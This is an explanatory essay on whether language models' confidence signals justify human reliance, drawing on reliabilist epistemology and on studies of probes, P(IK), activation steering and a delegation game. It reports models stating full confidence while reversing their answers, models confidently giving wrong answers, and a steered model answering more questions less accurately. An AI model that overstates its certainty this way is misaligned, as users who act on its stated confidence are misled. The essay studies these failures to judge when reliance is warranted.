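The view draws on reliabilism, a theory of what justifies beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* explains that, for reliabilists, whether a belief is justified depends on whether the process that caused it is reliable. The standard comparison comes from the philosopher David Armstrong, who in 1973, according to the encyclopedia, likened a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. A nurse may believe a reading of 38.5 °C, even though the thermometer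 does not understand fever, because such thermometers give high readings for patients with a fever and normal readings for patients without one.

### What counts as reliable

A thermometer stuck at 37 °C would be right every time in a test that included only healthy patients. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, start from Alvin Goldman's 1976 definition of reliability, which rules out such cases. A reliable process produces true beliefs in actual situations and would also do so in relevant situations that could have occurred but did not. The thermometer is unreliable by this definition because it would still show 37 °C if a patient had a fever.

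A confidence signal should be judged by what it would have shown if the model had answered incorrectly. If the model had named G12D instead of G12C as sotorasib's target, a good signal would have shown a lower number, but Signal A from the previous section would still have shown 0.70.

Goldman set a stricter condition for knowledge gained by perception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Henry, who points to a real barn in an area where he could easily have pointed to a fake barn front. He does not know that it is a barn, because he would have formed the same belief about a fake. If the same condition applied to confidence labels, no label below 100% could give knowledge, because some answers with that label are false and nothing on the screen shows which ones. The defensible claim is therefore that a label can justify believing an answer, since a belief can be justified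 despite a known rate of error.

### Reading a model as an instrument

Reliabilists disagree about how much the user must know about the record. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, discusses two conditions that the philosopher Ernest Sosa proposed for beliefs based on instruments. The instrument must actually be reliable in the situation, and the user must have a non-arbitrary reason to assume that it is, such as having seen it give good results many times or having heard from other people that it does. The supplier's published test would give the pharmacist such a reason. Neither condition requires her to know how the instrument works.

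Iizuka revises the first condition to require stability, a constant relation between the instrument's output and the world. A clock that always runs ten minutes fast never shows the right time, but someone who knows this can still use it to tell the time. A clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is useless. The user also needs good grounds for believing that the instrument is stable and a reliable way of turning its output into a belief. Signal B from the previous section is like the fast clock, in that its percentages are misleading but a user who has seen its graded record can correct for them.

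Iizuka gives the example of translation. ChatGPT often mistranslated technical terms of philosophy into Japanese, but its mistakes followed patterns, and a translator who had learned the patterns could correct them. If the company replaces the model, the patterns may change and the translator's knowledge may no longer apply. The meaning of a confidence score may change in the same way.

A user can also get mostly true beliefs from a fairly unreliable source by filtering its output. Let a be the share of the source's outputs that are true, and let b be the probability that the filter judges an output correctly, whether it is true or false. Bayes' theorem then gives

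P(true | accepted) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, 60 of every 100 answers are true, and the filter accepts 54 of them along with 4 of the 40 false ones. Of the 58 accepted answers, 93% are true. Iizuka's filter is the reader's own judgement, and he leaves open whether people can recognise a machine's falsehoods as well as they recognise a person's. A confidence signal with a threshold could serve as the filter instead, and its developer can measure b in advance. The result also depends heavily on the source. If only 20 answers in 100 are true, the same filter accepts 18 true and 8 false ones, so only 69% of the accepted answers are true.

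### Why a look inside is not required

Nobody can yet explain an answer from a large neural network the way a physicist can explain a thermometer's reading. Many researchers conclude that users need transparency, meaning methods that link a network's output to its inner workings. Durán rejects that conclusion in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*. On his theory, a machine-learning method is reliable if it tends to produce more outputs with scientific value than outputs without it, and researchers can establish this from evidence outside the algorithm.

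Durán calls such evidence "reliability indicators" and divides it into technical robustness, scientific practice and social processes. Technical robustness includes the past success of a system's algorithms and validation, such as comparing the system's predictions about a disease with the records of earlier patients. Scientific practice covers the expertise of the system's builders and how well its outputs fit established knowledge. The social processes are the debates in which researchers decide how much evidence to require and which errors to tolerate. The test results for a confidence signal would count as technical robustness.

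Durán's main positive example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers for drugs. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system drew on published biology, and its suggestion was consistent with what was known about how the virus enters cells. Other researchers objected that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses. The team behind the suggestion agreed that patients with weakened immune systems should not receive it, and later laboratory tests supported the original idea. Durán counts all of this as justification for believing the output, and none of it depended on tracing the computation.

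His argument against transparency rests on a much worse system. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish "criminal" from "non-criminal" faces, and reported an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán points out that someone could identify every function that led the network to label a face "criminal" and still have no reason to believe that the person was one. Justifying the output by the same functions that produced it would be circular. (He reads the 0.954 as meaning that the network classified about 95% of the photographs correctly. AUROC does not measure that, but his argument does not depend on it.)

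The face classifier is also a problem for anyone who thinks that a good test score is always enough. Durán judges that it passes on validation but fails on scientific practice, since criminality depends on law and social circumstances and no accepted theory connects it with the shape of a face. A reliabilist can blame the ground truth. The labels recorded who had been convicted or was wanted by the police, and the test showed that the network could reproduce those labels on one collection of photographs, which is a different task from recognising criminals.

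Durán also discusses a pneumonia model whose failure is less obvious. It predicted low risk for patients with asthma, and the prediction was statistically accurate. But the outcomes in the data reflected the care patients had received, which varied with their medical background. If a hospital sent asthma patients home because of their low scores, the patients would lose the care that had kept their risk low, and the prediction would no longer be accurate. The model therefore fails Goldman's counterfactual condition, however well it scores on past patients.

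Durán's case against requiring transparency is convincing, but transparency can still be useful. He concedes in a footnote that an explanation tool could help experts judge whether a system uses scientifically relevant features. Such a tool might have shown that the face classifier was relying on something irrelevant in the photographs. Looking inside a system can therefore reveal problems with its record, even if users don't need to do so before relying on a system whose record is good.

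The requirement of fit with established knowledge raises a harder difficulty. Durán requires either that the algorithm incorporate accepted scientific models or that researchers assess its outputs against existing science. A probe on a language model incorporates no pharmacological models, so researchers would have to assess the outputs. But if the pharmacist must compare each answer with the literature, she is no longer relying on the signal, because reliance means acting without an independent check. The requirement is compatible with reliance only if researchers can make the assessment once for a whole class of answers. Durán also does not say how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, so he identifies the relevant evidence but not how much of it is enough.

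### Reliance without moral trust

Dorsch and Deroy argue that the many policy guidelines calling for "trustworthy AI" have the wrong goal, because reliability is enough. Moral trust, as they use the term, means expecting someone to do the right thing for the right reasons, while reliance requires only consistent competence. In their example, you ask your partner, who has never cut hair before, to cut yours. You cannot rely on a skill your partner has never shown, but you may trust them to take care because your feelings matter to them. Moral trust makes up for missing evidence about competence. They argue that we don't need it for a system with a measured record, because we already have that evidence.

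Their main case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-welfare staff decide how to respond to calls reporting child mistreatment. The tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score that predicts how likely child-welfare services are to be involved with the family in the long term. An investigation is mandatory if the score is above a threshold. Below it, a screener decides whether to open one, using the score as one piece of information among others. A wrong score can leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless investigation.

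The screener needs to follow the tool when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. If she could always do that, the tool's errors would no longer expose anyone to harm through her decisions. Dorsch and Deroy therefore ask whether each proposed improvement would help her tell right scores from wrong ones.

Moral qualities would not help the screener. If a perfectly moral person produced the scores instead of the tool, she would still not know which scores were accurate, because a person can have good character without knowing which facts predict maltreatment. An amoral agent that understood those facts better would produce better scores. Emotions would not help either. If the tool could report that fear, and not sadness, had led it to score a case 15 out of 20, the screener would still have to work out what the fear was about. An explanation of the score would help her, but a system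 can produce one without feeling anything or understanding a moral norm.

They argue that it would help to add a second score showing how reliable the first one is. A case that scores 18 out of 20 with 80% confidence should be handled differently from one that scores 18 with 20% confidence. They would also include an explanation, such as a parent's recent drug charges, and a counterfactual, such as how far the confidence would fall without those charges in the file. They cite experiments in which people relied on a system more appropriately when they saw its confidence.

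They call such a system "quasi-metacognitive". Procedural metacognition is a person's or animal's ability to monitor its performance and adjust what it does next. The machine version takes its own decisions as input, compares them with an internal model, evaluates the difference and uses the result to control later decisions. They add "quasi" because a machine produces its scores by a very different mechanism, even if the scores serve a similar purpose. The screener, though, needs only the score and its record, so a fixed network that displays a tested probability and never adjusts itself would help her just as much.

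The argument about moral qualities is strong, but the proposed remedy is less precise than it needs to be. One of the scores Dorsch and Deroy suggest is the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positives that the system finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, F1 is 0.72. That figure describes a whole test set, so the screener would see the same 0.72 beside every call and couldn't use it to tell which scores to doubt. Logistic regression, which the Allegheny tool uses, gives a separate probability for each case. But the screening score is presumably already based on that probability, so a second score would need another source, such as the accuracy of past scores for similar calls.

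Dorsch and Deroy limit their argument to machine-learning systems trained on data with a ground truth, which developers can use to establish reliability. The Allegheny tool meets that condition only for predicting whether child-welfare services will later become involved with a family, which can be checked against records. Screeners, however, want to know whether a child is in danger now. They complain that the tool's score rises as allegations accumulate, even when parents in a custody dispute are reporting each other in retaliation. High confidence in the tool's prediction about such a family could be justified even if the child was perfectly safe.

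A language model fits the restriction less well because its initial training data show which word came next in a text, and the text may be false. But a developer who grades a large set of the model's answers about drug targets creates a ground truth for that task, and can train and test a probe against it. The argument then applies to the probe's score on such questions, whatever data the model was trained on.

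### How high the number must be

A user with a reliable score still has to decide when it is high enough. Let p be the probability that an answer is correct, B the benefit of relying on a correct answer and C the cost of relying on a wrong one, both measured against not relying at all. The expected gain from relying is

pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when pB is greater than C − pC, that is, when p(B + C) is greater than C. The rule is therefore to rely when

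p > C / (B + C)

If B = 1 and C = 9, the threshold is 0.9. An answer with p = 0.95 has an expected gain of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, while one with p = 0.87 has an expected loss of 0.30. The same rule applies when the pharmacist chooses between using an answer and checking it. If a check takes five minutes and an error loses her an hour, B is 5 and C is 55, so her threshold is about 0.92.

This is the strongest argument for the view that a tested signal is enough. The rule uses one fact about the machine, the probability p that it is right, and two facts about the user's situation. Understanding, honesty and self-knowledge matter only if they change p. The rule also explains why two people can reasonably act differently on the same score. For the screener, however, B and C mostly represent what the family gains or loses, and wrongly opening an investigation does a different kind of harm from wrongly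 declining one. She would need a separate threshold for each kind of error, and someone would have to decide how to weigh them.

The rule works only if p is calibrated, so a high AUROC is not enough. Suppose answers labelled "95%" are actually right 85% of the time. With B = 1 and C = 9, the user expects to gain 0.50 per answer but loses 0.50 on average. The true rate must also exceed the 90% threshold. If the observed rate is 92%, a developer needs about 700 graded answers to get a margin of error of two percentage points, which is just enough to distinguish 92% from 90%.

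A label that is accurate overall can still mislead about a particular case. Suppose three quarters of the answers labelled "92%" concern long-established drugs and are right 96% of the time, while the rest concern recent drugs and are right 80% of the time. The label is correct on average, since 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.92. Relying on these answers gains an average of 0.60 each for established drugs but loses 1.00 each for recent ones. Someone who asks the same mixture of questions as the test still gains 0.20 per answer, but someone who asks only about recent drugs loses by relying on the label. A reliabilist can reply that the supplier should report the record for recent drugs separately. That helps if there are enough graded answers, though it raises the old problem of deciding which class of cases is relevant.

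### When there is no answer key

Many questions that people put to language models have no agreed answer against which anyone could grade a signal. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a way to assess individual recommendations in such cases. They use questions with two options, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, and define four levels of what they call epistemic warrant:

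| Level | Where the recommendation has support |
|---|---|
| No Warrant | Not even in the situation described |
| Conditional | In the situation described, but not in every reasonable narrower version of it |
| Basic | In every reasonable narrower version, but not in every reasonable broader or related one |
| Strong | In all of these |

Nobody can observe warrant directly, so the researchers estimate it from the model's behaviour. They ask the same question ten more times, then reword it without changing the decision, for example by swapping the order of the options. They then ask about eight narrower situations, such as one involving engineering students, and eight broader or related ones, such as one involving high-school students. A recommendation that reverses on a repeat or a rewording is rated No Warrant. One that reverses in a narrower situation is rated Conditional at most, and one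 that reverses in a broader or related situation is rated Basic at most. A recommendation that never changes is rated Strong.

In a test of seven models on 100 questions, the procedure assigned No Warrant to 25 recommendations from GPT-5.6 Sol and 81 from Llama-3.1-8B. Stated confidence predicted the result poorly, with rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.64. GPT-5.4 mini and Llama-3.3-70B both reported 100% confidence about whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. Both changed their answer when the question was repeated and when it was reworded. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its recommendation never changed.

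To test whether the levels mean anything, Vardi and Sedoc compared them with the judgements of about 20 people on each question. Higher warrant correlated with greater agreement among people for all seven models (rank correlations from 0.15 to 0.59), and the correlation was statistically significant for six. In a second test, experts wrote or reviewed 40 questions and assigned each a level in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol's results matched the experts' level exactly on 60% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 nano's on 30%.

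These results show that the levels are not arbitrary, but agreement among people is a poor measure of truth. People split roughly 64 to 36 on whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, although the evidence against coal is overwhelming. The experts' levels are a better comparison, but they are also judgements about support, not records of how decisions turned out.

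Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for every recommendation by never changing its answers, and that repeated questions cannot remove a systematic error. They advise organisations to try a model on varied questions first and reject it if it gives nearly everything the same level. That would catch a model that is stubborn about everything, but not one with a fixed bias about a single subject, which is like the stuck thermometer. Iizuka's fast clock is useful because its output changes with the time and its owner has compared it with another clock. Rewording a question tests only whether the recommendation stays the same, and where there is no ground truth, there is nothing to compare it with.

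A user can use the levels to work out what to find out next. If a recommendation has Conditional warrant because it changes for engineering students, the user needs to know what the student is studying. The levels do not supply the p used in the decision rule, and Vardi and Sedoc say that their procedure cannot by itself settle whether to act. The same result might be enough for a low-stakes, reversible decision but not for a serious one.

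Reversals limit how often a model can be right. If it recommends a laptop in six of ten runs and a tablet in the other four, at most six of those replies can be right, whichever option is better. A user can therefore tell without an answer key that the model falls short of an accuracy threshold of 0.9, but consistent answers would not show that a model meets the threshold, because they can still be wrong.

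## The view that networks know what they know

A confidence signal is tested on a particular set of questions, but a pharmacist may next ask about a drug that came out after the test. Whether the test results still apply depends on why the signal worked. A calendar predicts the temperature in Oslo fairly well because July is warmer than January, and over several years it might be as accurate as a poor thermometer. But on an unusually cold day in July, the calendar's prediction is wrong while the thermometer still shows the cold, because only the thermometer responds to the temperature.

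On the view that networks know what they know, a network's internal state carries information about its own competence on the question at hand, beyond what the wording of the question reveals. "Know" need not imply anything conscious here. A probe could do well in most tests just by detecting how famous a drug is, since models usually answer questions about famous drugs correctly. The view holds that at least some confidence signals respond instead to whatever makes the particular answer right or wrong, such as whether the network has retrieved a fact about sotorasib or is filling a gap with a plausible protein. A signal of that kind should drop when retrieval fails, even for a drug that appeared in no test.

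If the claim is true, the pharmacist has a better reason to rely on the signal than an unexplained correlation would give her. Goldman's condition, from the previous section, concerns what the signal would have shown if the answer had been wrong. The signal's test record establishes this for questions like those tested, and an explanation of why the signal drops can extend the conclusion to other questions. Researchers can check the explanation by testing whether the signal carries over to new subjects, rises when the prompt supplies the missing fact, and falls when someone damages the parts of the network that produce the answer.

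### P(True) and P(IK)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested two measures of confidence in a family of Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. P(True), described in the first section, is the model's probability that an answer it has already written is true. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model would answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. To estimate P(IK), the researchers added an extra output to the network and trained it to predict whether the model would be right. The correct value of P(IK) is the share of the model's sampled answers that are right. The researchers describe P(True) as a question about the world and P(IK) as a question about the model.

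The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt labeled the options with letters. Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, although the models tended to overrate their own answers. P(True) worked better when the prompt also showed other answers the model had sampled. Most of these results improved with model size.

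P(IK) bears more directly on self-knowledge. After training only on trivia, it was quite good at picking out the arithmetic, story-completion and programming problems that the model could solve, though its percentages for them were poorly calibrated. Although the training had used only bare questions, P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant source material or a correct hint for a maths problem, and it responded appropriately to misleading hints. A signal that depended only on which topics are easy would not have changed, because a hint doesn't change the topic.

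Because P(IK) might still measure how hard a question is for any model, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different data. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, but in a further test, swapping their P(IK) training data had only a small effect. P(IK) could therefore have mostly captured how hard the questions were for both models.

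Four years later, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, gave ten small open models similar training. They used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and tested the models on topics left out of the training data. They defined accuracy on each question as the probability the model assigned to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on the unseen topics was 0.73.

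This support for the view is weaker than it looks, because Yax and colleagues also found that trained confidence can track the consistency of a model's answers more closely than their accuracy. They calculated consistency like the entropy-based score in the first section, as 1 minus the ratio of the options' entropy to its maximum. If a model gives one wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the other three options 0.01 each, its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Trained confidence never fell below 25%, the level of guessing, even though the model reliably chose a wrong option on many questions, where its accuracy was near 0. On arithmetic, where the test topics were close to the training topics, trained confidence correlated more strongly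 with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The ability that carries over to distant subjects is therefore mostly the ability to detect how settled the model's answer is. This still supports the view somewhat, because how settled an answer is depends on this network's state. But this ability, like semantic entropy, misses mistakes when the model's answer is settled. If the pharmacist's supplier trained the signal on general medicine, she should not assume that it detects confident errors about new cancer drugs.

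Yax and colleagues obtained the signal through training that added weights throughout the network, and the altered copy could no longer answer questions. The copy may have learned some of what it used to predict accuracy from this extra training, so the experiment cannot show how much was already in the original network. A probe on an unaltered network avoids this problem.

### Reading competence from the question alone

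Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested such a probe on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model had generated anything, and then let the model answer. They averaged the hidden states for the questions that the model got right, did the same for the ones it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction w. The score of a new hidden state h is its position along that direction:

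score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. In a toy case with two numbers per state, let the average be (4, 5) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and μ is (2.5, 3). A new state of (4, 4) scores (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.7, on the side of the right answers. The score is not a probability, and turning it into one would need a separate calibration step.

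The researchers chose the best layer for each model using 10,000 trivia questions, then calculated the direction from about 48,000 others. Without further training, they applied this direction to questions about notable people's birth years, the countries cities are in, Olympic gold medals and simple sums, and to GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. All the questions required free-form answers, so the models could not score by picking an option at random.

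They compared the probe with two methods that ignore the network's internals. One was the model's stated confidence. The other was a classifier that read only the question's text, which a separate model had converted into a list of 3,072 numbers. They trained this classifier on the same trivia questions as the probe, with the same labels for whether the model had answered correctly. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models, calculated from the study's results for each.

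| Test questions | Probe | Question-text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Maths story problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. On birth years and cities, the probe did better than both alternatives for every model. This reversal is the study's best evidence that the probe picked up more than subject matter and wording. Both methods learned from the same questions and labels, so if the probe had picked up only those features, it should have transferred no better than the classifier. But the probe's simplicity may explain some of its advantage, since it only subtracted two averages while the classifier had to fit thousands of weights,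 and simpler methods often transfer better. Applying the same subtraction to the text representations would show how much of the advantage comes from the hidden states.

On the medal questions, which combine a sport, an event and a year, the probe's lead was small, and for Qwen 2.5 7B the text classifier did better. On the story problems, no method scored above about 0.60 for any model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe this as a failure to transfer to arithmetic reasoning. But the same direction works well on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", so the difficulty seems to be the number of steps rather than the arithmetic. A trivia-trained probe might therefore help the pharmacist with sotorasib's target, but probably not with a child's dose that she must calculate from weight and kidney function.

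A network may still have information about its success on story problems even if a probe fails to transfer to them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a direction on each set of questions separately, and each worked reasonably well on new questions of the same kind. But the directions for the smaller sets were mostly at right angles to one another, so a state could move a long way along one without moving along another. The exceptions were the directions for cities and birth years, which partly aligned with each other and with the trivia direction. These models, at least, seem to have no single signal of competence that one probe could use for every kind of question.

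The study also suggests that larger models have a clearer signal. The evidence is weak, because only one model had 70 billion parameters, and its probe had the second-lowest AUROC on birth years. Cohen and colleagues found that model size alone did not seem to help, and that smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

Some models replied "I don't know" despite being urged to answer in a fixed format. In an unplanned result, the probe's scores were consistently lower for these questions than for those the models tried to answer and got wrong. The training labels marked both cases as incorrect, so the probe could not have learned the distinction from them. The probe's direction appears to capture something close to the model's tendency to attempt an answer.

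### The first tokens of reasoning

A probe applied to the question must predict success before the model starts its solution. Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, so a probe can also use hidden states from that reasoning. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, examined how early the hidden states can be used to predict whether a solution will succeed. He gave 1,500 competition-style maths problems, half easy and half hard, to Qwen3-8B, which is trained in step-by-step reasoning, and to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not specialise in it. He then trained a logistic-regression probe on the final layer's hidden states after 4, 8, 16 and more tokens of reasoning.

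After four tokens, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.84. After eight, it was more than 0.21 above the best baseline, which combined next-token entropy with the length of the text so far and reached 0.59. Four tokens are barely enough for "To solve this problem", so the model has usually written nothing a reader could check. David concludes that the network's assessment of its own success forms well before it states an answer.

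However, the baselines were weak. Text length can hardly help when every text is cut at the same point, and neither baseline used the problem's difficulty. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so easy problems account for about 73% of its right answers and 18% of its wrong ones. A rule that used only the problem's difficulty group would have an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.73 − 0.18) / 2, or about 0.77. It is fairer to measure the probe within each group. After four tokens, it reached 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, still well above guessing, and after 32 tokens it reached 0.84 and 0.76.

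David removed cases where the text gave the answer away, but warns that subtler hints, such as part of a number, could remain for a classifier to exploit. The probe could also do well by predicting which solutions would reach the 512-token limit before finishing, if the grading counted unfinished solutions as wrong. Of the 1,500 solutions, 566 were unfinished at that limit.

Together, David's result and the question-only study suggest that information about success on multi-step problems is present early, but that a probe needs training on such problems to find it. An operator could use a low score to stop a bad solution after a few tokens, even if it is uncertain why the score is low.

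### What an intervention shows

A probe's score may predict a model's success very well even if nothing in the network depends on the quantity the probe measures, just as a barometer can predict a storm without causing it. To find out whether anything does depend on that quantity, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe the effects.

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a P(IK) probe depends on the same components that produce the answer. They call this the shared circuits hypothesis, where a circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. The alternative is that the network estimates its uncertainty in a separate calculation elsewhere. They studied eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and trained each probe to predict the share of 32 sampled answers that were correct.

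In their first experiment they ran each question three times. The first run was normal. In another, they replaced the tokens naming the subject with zeros, so that "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" lost the person's name. In the last, they kept the name blanked out but restored a single hidden state from the normal run, which shows how much of the lost information passes through that place. If the answer and the confidence share a circuit, restoring a state should bring both back by the same proportion:

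(m_restored − m_blank) / (m_normal − m_blank) = (p_restored − p_blank) / (p_normal − p_blank)

Here m is the probability of the correct answer's first token and p is the probe's score. Suppose blanking out the name lowers m from 0.9 to 0.1 and p from 0.8 to 0.2. If restoring one state brings p halfway back, to 0.5, then m should also come halfway back, to 0.5. Over 100 factual questions, this prediction usually accounted for more than 60% of the variation in m.

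Their other experiments removed components by setting each component's output to zero. When components were removed one at a time, the change in the probe's score predicted the loss of accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set. The fit was looser than before, with the change in score accounting for a median of 33% of the variation in accuracy loss. In 27 of the 38 combinations, the probe's average score after the removal was itself a better-than-chance estimate of the model's remaining accuracy.

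This last result comes closest to testing Goldman's condition. When the researchers made the model worse at answering, the score tended to fall with its accuracy. An unexplained correlation in undamaged models gives no reason to expect that. But some of the agreement may have a less interesting cause. Removing an early or late component can leave a model unable to write coherent text, and such damage would disturb almost anything that a probe reads in the last layer.

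The restoring experiment also leaves out the cases that matter most to a user. Teplica and colleagues excluded questions where the correct answer had a probability of 0.05 or less, because there was no correct answer to trace. The model was confidently wrong on some of these questions, and the researchers suggest that the probe may have been following the path to the wrong answer. A shared circuit for the answer and the confidence would explain why confidence falls when retrieval breaks down and why it stays high when the network retrieves a falsehood.

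None of this shows that the network uses its confidence for anything, because the probe is not part of the network. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether Gemma 3 27B uses its confidence when it can choose among four answers or decline. The researchers took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to declining and 25 on which the preference was weak, and subtracted the average hidden states to get a direction. They then added small multiples of this direction to the model's hidden states as it processed 500 other questions, a technique called activation steering. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when steered hardest towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered hardest towards high confidence.

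A shift that large shows that later parts of the network respond to the direction, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence. The researchers defined it by the gap between answering and declining, so it could partly be a direction for declining. A follow-up analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but its measure of confidence included the probability of the option to decline, which is very close to the outcome that confidence was supposed to explain.

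*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* (2026) avoids most of this difficulty. It derives its directions from how uncertain the logits were on questions where the model simply chose an answer. The same directions carried over to other question sets, to the model's stated confidence and to its choices about whether to delegate a question. Steering along them changed how often the model delegated. Because delegation played no part in finding the directions, the result is better evidence that the network uses one internal quantity for several purposes.

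Removing the directions had a weaker and more selective effect than adding to them. The paper concludes that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary, so the network can presumably reach the same decision through other mechanisms. An operator who monitored only these directions could miss changes in those mechanisms.

Steering can also change a model's confidence without giving it any new facts. Steering Gemma from the lowest to the highest confidence raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on the ones it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. If it kept answering the original third, it got about 51% of the additional questions right. The word "know" implies both that a network uses a confidence signal and that the signal goes with being right. An intervention can establish the first, but only graded answers can establish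 the second. The case for relying on a signal because of its mechanism needs both.

### A test that needs no self-report

Psychologists cannot ask a monkey how sure it is, so they let it skip trials and check whether it skips the hard ones. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this method to language models. A model that says it is unsure may be imitating the way people write about doubt, but sounding uncertain gains it nothing in Ackerman's Delegate Game.

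The model first answers a set of questions in an ordinary test. In the game, the prompt shows it 50 earlier questions with an imaginary teammate's results. The model must then answer each new question or pass it to the teammate, with instructions to maximise the team's total of correct answers. Suppose the teammate is right 60% of the time, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on each of five questions and a 30% chance on each of five others. Either alone would average six right answers out of ten. The team would average 7.5 if the model answered the first five and delegated the rest, but the model can gain the extra 1.5 only if it can tell the two groups apart.

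Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. He used graduate-level science questions and obscure factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. A model could do fairly well by delegating questions that look hard, so he controlled for features such as topic, question length and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For models that return token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then measured the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after removing what those features predict, between the model's decision to answer and its success in the earlier test.

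Many models showed a statistically significant correlation, but the highest was only 0.3, and few models showed one on all four sets of questions. Success in a single test is a crude measure of confidence, since a model can be right by luck. When Ackerman instead used the entropy of the answer probabilities from the earlier test, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

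The models also used their confidence poorly. Surface features often predicted their decisions as accurately as their own uncertainty did, and nearly 30% of the features that had a significant effect shifted the model's decisions in the wrong direction. Several models, for example, delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at them. OpenAI's models nearly always delegated too few questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better partner would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones.

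Ackerman says he cannot be certain he removed every surface cue. Companies may also have trained some models to treat certain kinds of question as difficult, and those models could delegate well without using any internal signal. Or candidate answers may compete with the option to delegate as the model generates its reply, so that a weak answer loses without any assessment of confidence. To test this last explanation, he ran a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer or delegate, then saw the question again before answering. The effect was smaller but generally remained.

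The game measures how a model acts on its confidence, but an operator with access to token probabilities or hidden states can make that decision instead. The pharmacist's supplier could set its own threshold and ignore the model's tendency to answer. The gain would depend on the signal. In Ackerman's multiple-choice tests, the AUROC of the most likely answer's probability ranged from about 0.5 to 0.75, so even the best threshold would have accepted many wrong answers.

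## The view that the signals track something other than correctness

Correct answers tend to come from easier questions, to concern better-known people and drugs, and to repeat facts that appeared often in the training data. A probe that detects any of these traits will score well above 0.5 on an ordinary mix of questions. The sceptic thinks that most confidence signals work this way. On this view, a high confidence value means that the network usually answers questions of this kind correctly, or that it is recalling something, and the value would be just as high if what it recalled were false.

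The sceptic can accept the test results and still worry about the errors the signals miss. A signal that tracks difficulty or familiarity will miss a wrong answer about a famous drug, though it will flag an invented protein for an obscure one, where the pharmacist might have been cautious anyway.

### What difficulty alone can do

Suppose half of the pharmacist's questions concern established drugs, which a model gets right 90% of the time, and half concern recent drugs, which it gets right 30% of the time. A signal is 1 for every established drug and 0 for every recent one. Out of 100 answers, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. Established drugs account for 45 of the right answers (75%) and 5 of the wrong ones (12.5%). The signal's AUROC is therefore 0.5 + (0.75 − 0.125) / 2, or 0.81, even though it uses no information from the answers.

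Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the problem as a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

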